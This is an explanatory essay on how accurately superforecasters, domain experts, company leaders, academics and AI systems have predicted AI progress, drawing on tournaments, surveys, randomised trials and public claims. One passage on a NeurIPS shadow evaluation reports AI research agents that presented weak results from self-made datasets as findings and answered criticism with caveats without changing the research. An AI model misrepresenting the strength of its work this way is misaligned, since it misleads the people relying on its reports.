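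Spending on AI also surprised people. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. One rough estimate put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $60 million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says the price of computing power had already moved outside the tournament's 90% range.

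Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, so the tournament results don't help us decide whom to believe about the more distant future. The quality of some forecasts is also in doubt. One participant says the organisers seem to have counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. Another remembers people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

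### Why do medians beat most individuals?

Combining forecasts reduces the harm done by careless answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so asking many people mattered more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

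The reason is easiest to see with averages. Suppose three forecasters give an event a 10%, 40% and 70% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, for an average of 0.42. The average of their forecasts is 40%, which has a squared error of 0.36. The improvement of 0.06 equals the variance of the three forecasts, as it does for any set of forecasts:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

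Here "error" means squared error. The average forecast is therefore at least as good as the typical forecaster, and its advantage grows as people disagree more. The person who said 70% did even better, but nobody could have known beforehand to pick her. The median in this example is also 40%. Medians don't obey the formula exactly, but one absurd answer can't move them far.

Combining forecasts removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose that each forecaster is as likely to be too high as too low, with an expected squared error of 1, and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is then

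ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and a hundred forecasters reduce the error to 0.01. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters reduce it to 0.55, and a hundred only to 0.505. Most superforecasters had the same doubts about AI, so they erred in the same direction, which is why the median superforecaster could be so wrong about the Olympiad.

Even the tournament's median forecasts didn't beat trend extrapolation, though they showed weak signs of beating a forecast of no change.

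### A survey of AI enthusiasts

Forecasters did much better at predicting AI benchmark scores in a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed the 421 participants' answers. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, decades earlier than the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys.

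They forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025. They could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
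| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the result about 81% of the time, almost exactly what good calibration requires. Every forecaster on a question is scored against the same outcome, so the figure could have been quite different in another year.

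The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its model o3 while people were still filling in the survey, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low. The median afterwards was about 10% too high because people overreacted to the news. The combined forecast was 40%.

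The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been more reasonable than it looks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, because other analyses had put the share of such questions at 5% to 10%. But if OpenAI's later audit is right, a model that solved only the sound questions could have scored at most about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. In that case, the forecasters misjudged the test and may also have misjudged the models.

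For Cybench, some forecasters had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they might suggest that the companies' models were dangerous. A background in machine learning is little help in predicting that kind of corporate behaviour.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Accurately forecasting what models can do evidently wasn't enough to predict how much customers would pay for them.

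The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge by. On the biological threat, according to Epoch AI, forecasters correctly doubted that a model could invent a novel threat but mistakenly thought it wouldn't help a beginner much.

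The survey can't show whether AI specialists forecast better than superforecasters, because AI Digest had no separate group of superforecasters answering the same questions. The survey was also an easier test than the 2022 tournament, because respondents had to forecast only about a year ahead and already knew how quickly language models had improved since ChatGPT.

People who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than the rest. On the benchmarks, those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. So when a person expects human-level AI is a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year's benchmark scores.

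Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of about 400, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those are good results, but they cover only staff who agreed to share their names. Lifland, who also works there, kept his entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey for 2026, which closed in January, and its forecasts resolve at the end of the year.

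### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's forecasters were mostly junior. The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited more eminent people for a panel that has answered questions about AI every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes its purpose as tracking the beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the public in numbers that someone can later check. At its launch, the panel included:

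- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors
- 76 people from industry, of whom 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists
- 119 specialists in AI policy
- 60 superforecasters
- about 1,400 members of the public

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

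The forecast was clearly too low, since the question can no longer resolve below 33%. But a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Each solved problem adds nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's result is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

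The panel also seems to have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly. OpenAI and Alpöge announced solutions to two of the problems in the autumn of 2026. But the experts disagreed a lot, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

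More forecasts will soon be ready to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted near-term progress on METR's time horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time. METR has since switched to a set of longer tasks, so graders may first have to decide which set to use.

The institute plans to compare the professions' accuracy as questions resolve. It may not find much difference, because their forecasts were so similar. In the first three surveys, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance. As groups, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar answers, though individuals within each group disagreed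 widely.

Superforecasters differed from the experts more often. They predicted less progress in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. They also predicted less progress than the experts in 2022. If AI keeps exceeding both groups' expectations, the experts will again be more accurate, whether or not they have special insight into individual questions.

The institute initially misreported one of the panel's best-known results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

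Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is fairly sure that 30% of colleagues will choose the slow description will give the same answer, 30%, as one who is almost certain of it. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording.

A second objection was that even the "slow" description included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought this was close to human-level AI and complained that panelists had no way to say they expected less. One of the report's authors replied that those panelists could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level.

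### Can AI systems replace the human forecasters?

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems forecast events, using new, automatically generated questions so that the answers can't be in the training data. Some questions are about published data, such as economic statistics and share prices. Others come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events, which require more judgment.

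By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models that break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine their estimates. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

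For Cassi's system, the institute calculated a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were about 0.15. The data don't show a clear difference between any of these systems and the superforecasters, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate. The comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

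Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputed similar claims earlier in the year. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on the platform questions at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one still did in April. Cassi's later result made the first point out of date, but the second still applies to the preliminary table, on which 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in July.

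People have done better in other tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems scored below Metaculus's professional forecasters in each of the four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, although the gap in one quarter could have been due to chance. It casts doubt on several papers that claim parity based on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

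ForecastBench also covers many subjects, and superforecasters badly underestimated AI benchmark scores in 2022. A system that matches them on share prices and elections could still underestimate the next language model's scores as badly.

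## What do laboratory staff and specialists in other fields know that academics do not?

One forecaster in the 2022 tournament explained in a comment under Steinhardt's 2023 post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score. He had learned it many months before the public did. One reader replied that he should have used what he knew, because this would have made the combined forecast more accurate. Another objected that a promise of confidentiality also applies on a forecasting site. If most insiders behave as he did, forecasting records leave out the people with the best information about upcoming models.

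### What do company staff learn early?

Private information can matter a great deal over short periods. On 13 December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, submitted her forecasts to AI Digest's survey. About a week later OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on FrontierMath than earlier models. Anyone at OpenAI who had already seen that result could have corrected her forecast for that benchmark, which was too low. She overestimated progress on nearly every other benchmark, so general pessimism doesn't explain the error.

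In autumn 2026, METR, an outside organization, got unusually close access to Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on its released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

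The unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 on the same type of index after adding newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

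Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

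Anthropic also had a stake in the answer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile asking the industry to slow down, and evidence of fast progress supports that request too.

Even Anthropic's employees may not know how much AI is helping them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

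### Scoring company leaders' forecasts

Amodei made the best-known insider forecast of recent years on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." After twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. The first claim is fairly firm, but "may" makes the second almost impossible to prove wrong.

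Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Based on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is rough evidence, but both figures are far below the 90% Amodei predicted.

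Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the more charitable reading of Amodei's forecast, that he meant code at Anthropic. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, assessed the forecast a little over seven months after he made it. By then Amodei had said in an interview that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood believed, based partly on private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and about half of the code merged into shared projects across the company. The post's author had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, so Redwood wasn't a neutral judge either.

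Redwood expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's forecast. In January 2026, about ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, who runs the company's Claude Code product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of its code (Fortune, 2026). His claim was only a post on X, and Redwood had already rejected another employee's public claim of 90% as false. But if Cherny was even roughly right, Amodei's forecast for Anthropic was right about the direction, though several months too early. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that it was too glib but not far wrong.

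The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI does 90% of that work without taking any of her time. She saves 36% of her time, so she can do about 1.6 times as much. Redwood likewise guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

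Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted how far ahead it would get in programming. That is a respectable record for predictions about a whole decade, but someone whose errors run to a year or two can't be relied on for a forecast with a three-month window. In the same March 2025 conversation, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields within two to four years. Nobody can fully score that prediction until 2029.

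OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

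OpenAI got the date right by the definition it chose, but it also did the measuring and could move staff and chips to the project if it fell behind. An outside forecaster can't do any of these things, so a company meeting its own goal is weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's correct forecast. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and its value as a test will depend on whether anyone outside the company can check the result.

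Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was an insider who expected too much. In July 2026 he told employees that the development of AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a Reuters recording quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected*. Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code when they planned a reorganisation in January and February. Meta acted on those expectations in May, when it laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, according to The Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*.

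Zuckerberg's remark is more believable than most because AI executives rarely gain by admitting slow progress. But slow technology was also a convenient explanation for a reorganisation that had gone badly, and he knew much more about Meta's projects than about its rivals'. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved faster than before during the same months. Zuckerberg then predicted more significant benefits from Meta's AI spending within three to six months, but didn't say what would count as significant.

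### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which METR compared what people expected of AI tools with what the tools did for their users. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public software projects in the study, and paid them $150 an hour.

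Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. This order matters because programmers who already knew they could use AI might have chosen tasks that suited it. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

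Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result. The machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities with leading computer science programmes. All the forecasters received detailed information about the study and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

| | Effect of AI on completion time | A task that takes an hour without AI |
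|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The machine learning experts, economists and programmers all expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The machine learning experts' forecasts were no more accurate than the economists' and less accurate than those of the programmers, who knew the projects. The measured effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the forecasts.

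The programmers' estimate *afterwards* is the most surprising figure, because by then they had done the work. They weren't bad at estimating time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. But a programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she gets no feedback on how much difference AI made. Kahneman and Klein would expect poor intuition under those conditions. Anthropic's employees have the same problem when they estimate how much faster AI makes them.

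Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warn against applying the result to small projects started from scratch or to unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

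The result also went out of date quickly. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, AI appeared to reduce completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, and the first only just extends to the reduction that the machine learning experts had predicted for the earlier tools.

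METR doesn't trust the new figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that some refused to take part for this reason, and that METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than it measured.

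A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

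### Virologists and the virology test

Unlike the programmers and machine learning experts, who expected too much of AI, biologists underestimated how well it would do on a test in their own field. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the practical knowledge, rarely found in textbooks, needed to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses and how to fix it. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

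*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on this test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. In a separate comparison with individual virologists, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialties.

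So the specialists were wrong by at least five years about a test of their own expertise, and the superforecasters did no better. Both groups were probably judging how hard the questions are for people, as the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys seem to have done with folding laundry and research mathematics. A virologist knows that people need years in the lab to learn this material, but has no particular reason to know how much of it a language model can learn from papers, protocols and online discussions.

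The error also affected their forecast of epidemic risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the top team. Anyone who stood by both estimates should have raised the first about fivefold when the institute announced o3's result.

That adjustment may have been too large, because a high score on the test doesn't mean that a beginner with a chatbot can do the experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory procedures with or without language models. The models probably helped them get through more of the intermediate steps, but didn't substantially increase the number who completed complex procedures. The virologists may have been right that laboratory skill is hard to acquire from a text, even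 if they were wrong about the test.

### Authors grade AI versions of their own papers

Specialists' judgments are more reliable when they are assessing a finished piece of work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but hadn't yet made them public, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to Claude Opus 4.8, extra money for computing and full access to the web. The two teams then reviewed the agent's work.

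Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer because nobody has published it, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Ordinary conference reviewers often know much less about a paper's subject. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the one that is accepted.

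The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human teams. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

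Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. Those reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research. So AI could do part of the judging in this case, but the agents made poor use of it.

The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, so the first agent's software is less likely to have caused its failures. They haven't yet reported results for Opus 5 or Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra came out after their paper. The reviewers' verdict is good evidence about the agents of summer 2026. It doesn't conflict with OpenAI's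 announcement about its research intern, which only has to do well-defined tasks under human direction.

### Judging a result and predicting its date

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and knew what a correct answer looked like, but they were less reliable at predicting how soon AI would solve them. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, the Fields medallist Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Within two months, the best score was 24%. In summer 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, an even harder set of research-level problems. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's remark, it declared that set saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too close to the maximum for the set to distinguish them. Tao was talking about the original benchmark and gave no probability, so it is hard to score his prediction exactly,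 but he was clearly too cautious.

An author reviewing an AI's paper has to know the question, the earlier work and the usual mistakes, but to predict when an AI will write a good one, she would have to know how quickly models are improving, what companies will train them on and how much they will spend. Years of research on viruses or number theory don't teach these things. Staff at AI companies know more about them, but as Amodei and Zuckerberg show, that isn't enough to predict the timing to within a few months.

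Specialists also misjudge some things about AI in their field. The authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study could read the whole paper and say what was wrong with it. METR's programmers had to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, and they got even the direction of the difference wrong. For a question like that, a randomised trial is much better evidence than its participants' opinions.

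Forecasters can use specialists' verdicts if they decide beforehand which ones would change their minds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. The main question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029. METR measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

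| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement would disappear, nearly all of it because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. A score above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly change either group's forecast, since many participants already expected that by 2027. Kirgis and colleagues' test is much closer to the month-long projects than RE-Bench is, so a superforecaster who would be persuaded by success at those projects should pay attention when authors start accepting the AI versions of their papers.

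The sample included only eight experts, and just one had a doctorate in computer science. METR's later work at Anthropic does not settle the question either. METR measured a doubling, which is less than a threefold increase, at a single company, and it used benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

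## How have prominent researchers' public predictions turned out?

Results from surveys and tournaments rarely show who predicted what, but journalists usually quote individuals, and often the same few famous academics. Selective examples can make almost any of them look wise or foolish, so a fair check needs a rule for choosing cases. A reasonable rule is to include only claims by named academics that have a known date, are on record in their original words, and are specific enough to be proved false. This includes claims that AI will "never" do something, which could be proved false at any time, but excludes claims that something "might" happen. The cases should include both hits and misses from machine learning researchers, theorists and critics of language models.

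### Lists of famous failures

Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, includes the best-known one, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon outdo radiologists. Such archives don't record how many predictions a researcher made in total, so they can't show how often that researcher was wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated researcher who makes 100 forecasts with 90% confidence will be wrong about ten times. In an online thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, the person asking could name only the one about radiologists.

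People who collect predictions also shorten them. The archive gives Hinton's predicted date as 2021, but he added that it might take ten years, according to the fuller quotation in The New Republic. The archive also counts him as wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown, although the prediction he put a date on was that AI would do better than radiologists.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in 2024 that FrontierMath would resist AI for several years, and he was wrong. A list of failed predictions would include that remark but leave out what he wrote in 2023, that AI of 2026, properly used, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". This earlier prediction looks far-sighted after Alpöge's work with Claude.

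### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the prediction on stage in Toronto in late 2016. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

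Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis and his advice to stop training radiologists. He thinks Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction but not to give the advice. Even the prediction came true only in part. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology programs, but most look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they weren't trained on.

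General-purpose models were also well behind radiologists on difficult cases in September 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 hard cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five AI models, 30%. Newer models may do much better. Hinton's five years clearly passed before AI could do what he described, but a 2025 score can't show what AI could do when his ten years ended in November 2026.

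The advice failed more plainly. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is a shortage. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes two reasons Hinton gave in June 2026 for his mistake. The first is that hospitals order more scans when scans become cheaper to read. The second is that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

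Rising demand can't be the whole explanation. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had taken over all the interpretation and the rest of the work had grown in line with the caseload, hospitals would have needed only 80% as much of radiologists' time as before (0.64 × 1.25). Cheap enough scans might have raised demand further, but a simpler explanation is that AI still doesn't do most of the reading, partly because, by law, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

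Hinton could have found a warning in radiology's earlier experience with software. In 1998, after good results in trials, American regulators approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Researchers later examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that doctors in clinics using such software took 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers.

He had also seen neural networks adopted faster in speech recognition. In an interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Yann LeCun recalls that basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that it helped. Someone who had just watched that happen may have thought five years was more than enough time for radiology.

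People who knew what radiologists do made better predictions. Harvey, a physician, argued in *Why AI will not replace radiologists* (2018) that higher productivity would increase demand for radiologists. Gans and his co-authors, who had looked into radiologists' work, listed five tasks that would still need a person, at least in the short and medium term.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes what he got right, but being right about the direction is a much weaker claim than the one he originally made. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, uses the episode to argue that Hinton also goes beyond his expertise when he warns about AI's dangers. The episode is good evidence about his knowledge of hospitals,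 but it doesn't show much about his knowledge of neural networks.

### LeCun on what text can teach

LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, made his best-known prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Its model, trained on text and computer code, could answer questions of this kind.

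LeCun reasoned from what writers state outright. Few people write that objects move with the table under them, but many write about spilled drinks and trays of glasses, and a model that has to predict such stories can learn this pattern without reading it stated. He could reply that his main concern was machines that predict what happens in a video or act in the physical world, and one correct answer about a table doesn't settle whether text is enough for that. But he chose the table example himself and said that a model would never learn it from text.

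In 2016, LeCun had been right about something more important, which was how AI systems would do most of their learning. In a talk at NeurIPS, he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labelled answers made up most of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry on top. Rewards were in fashion at the time because DeepMind's AlphaGo had just used them to beat a champion at Go. Developers have since built language models mostly by having them predict unlabelled text, as his comparison implied, although rewards have become more important now that companies use them to train models to reason. LeCun foresaw this method but later underestimated how much models could learn from text.

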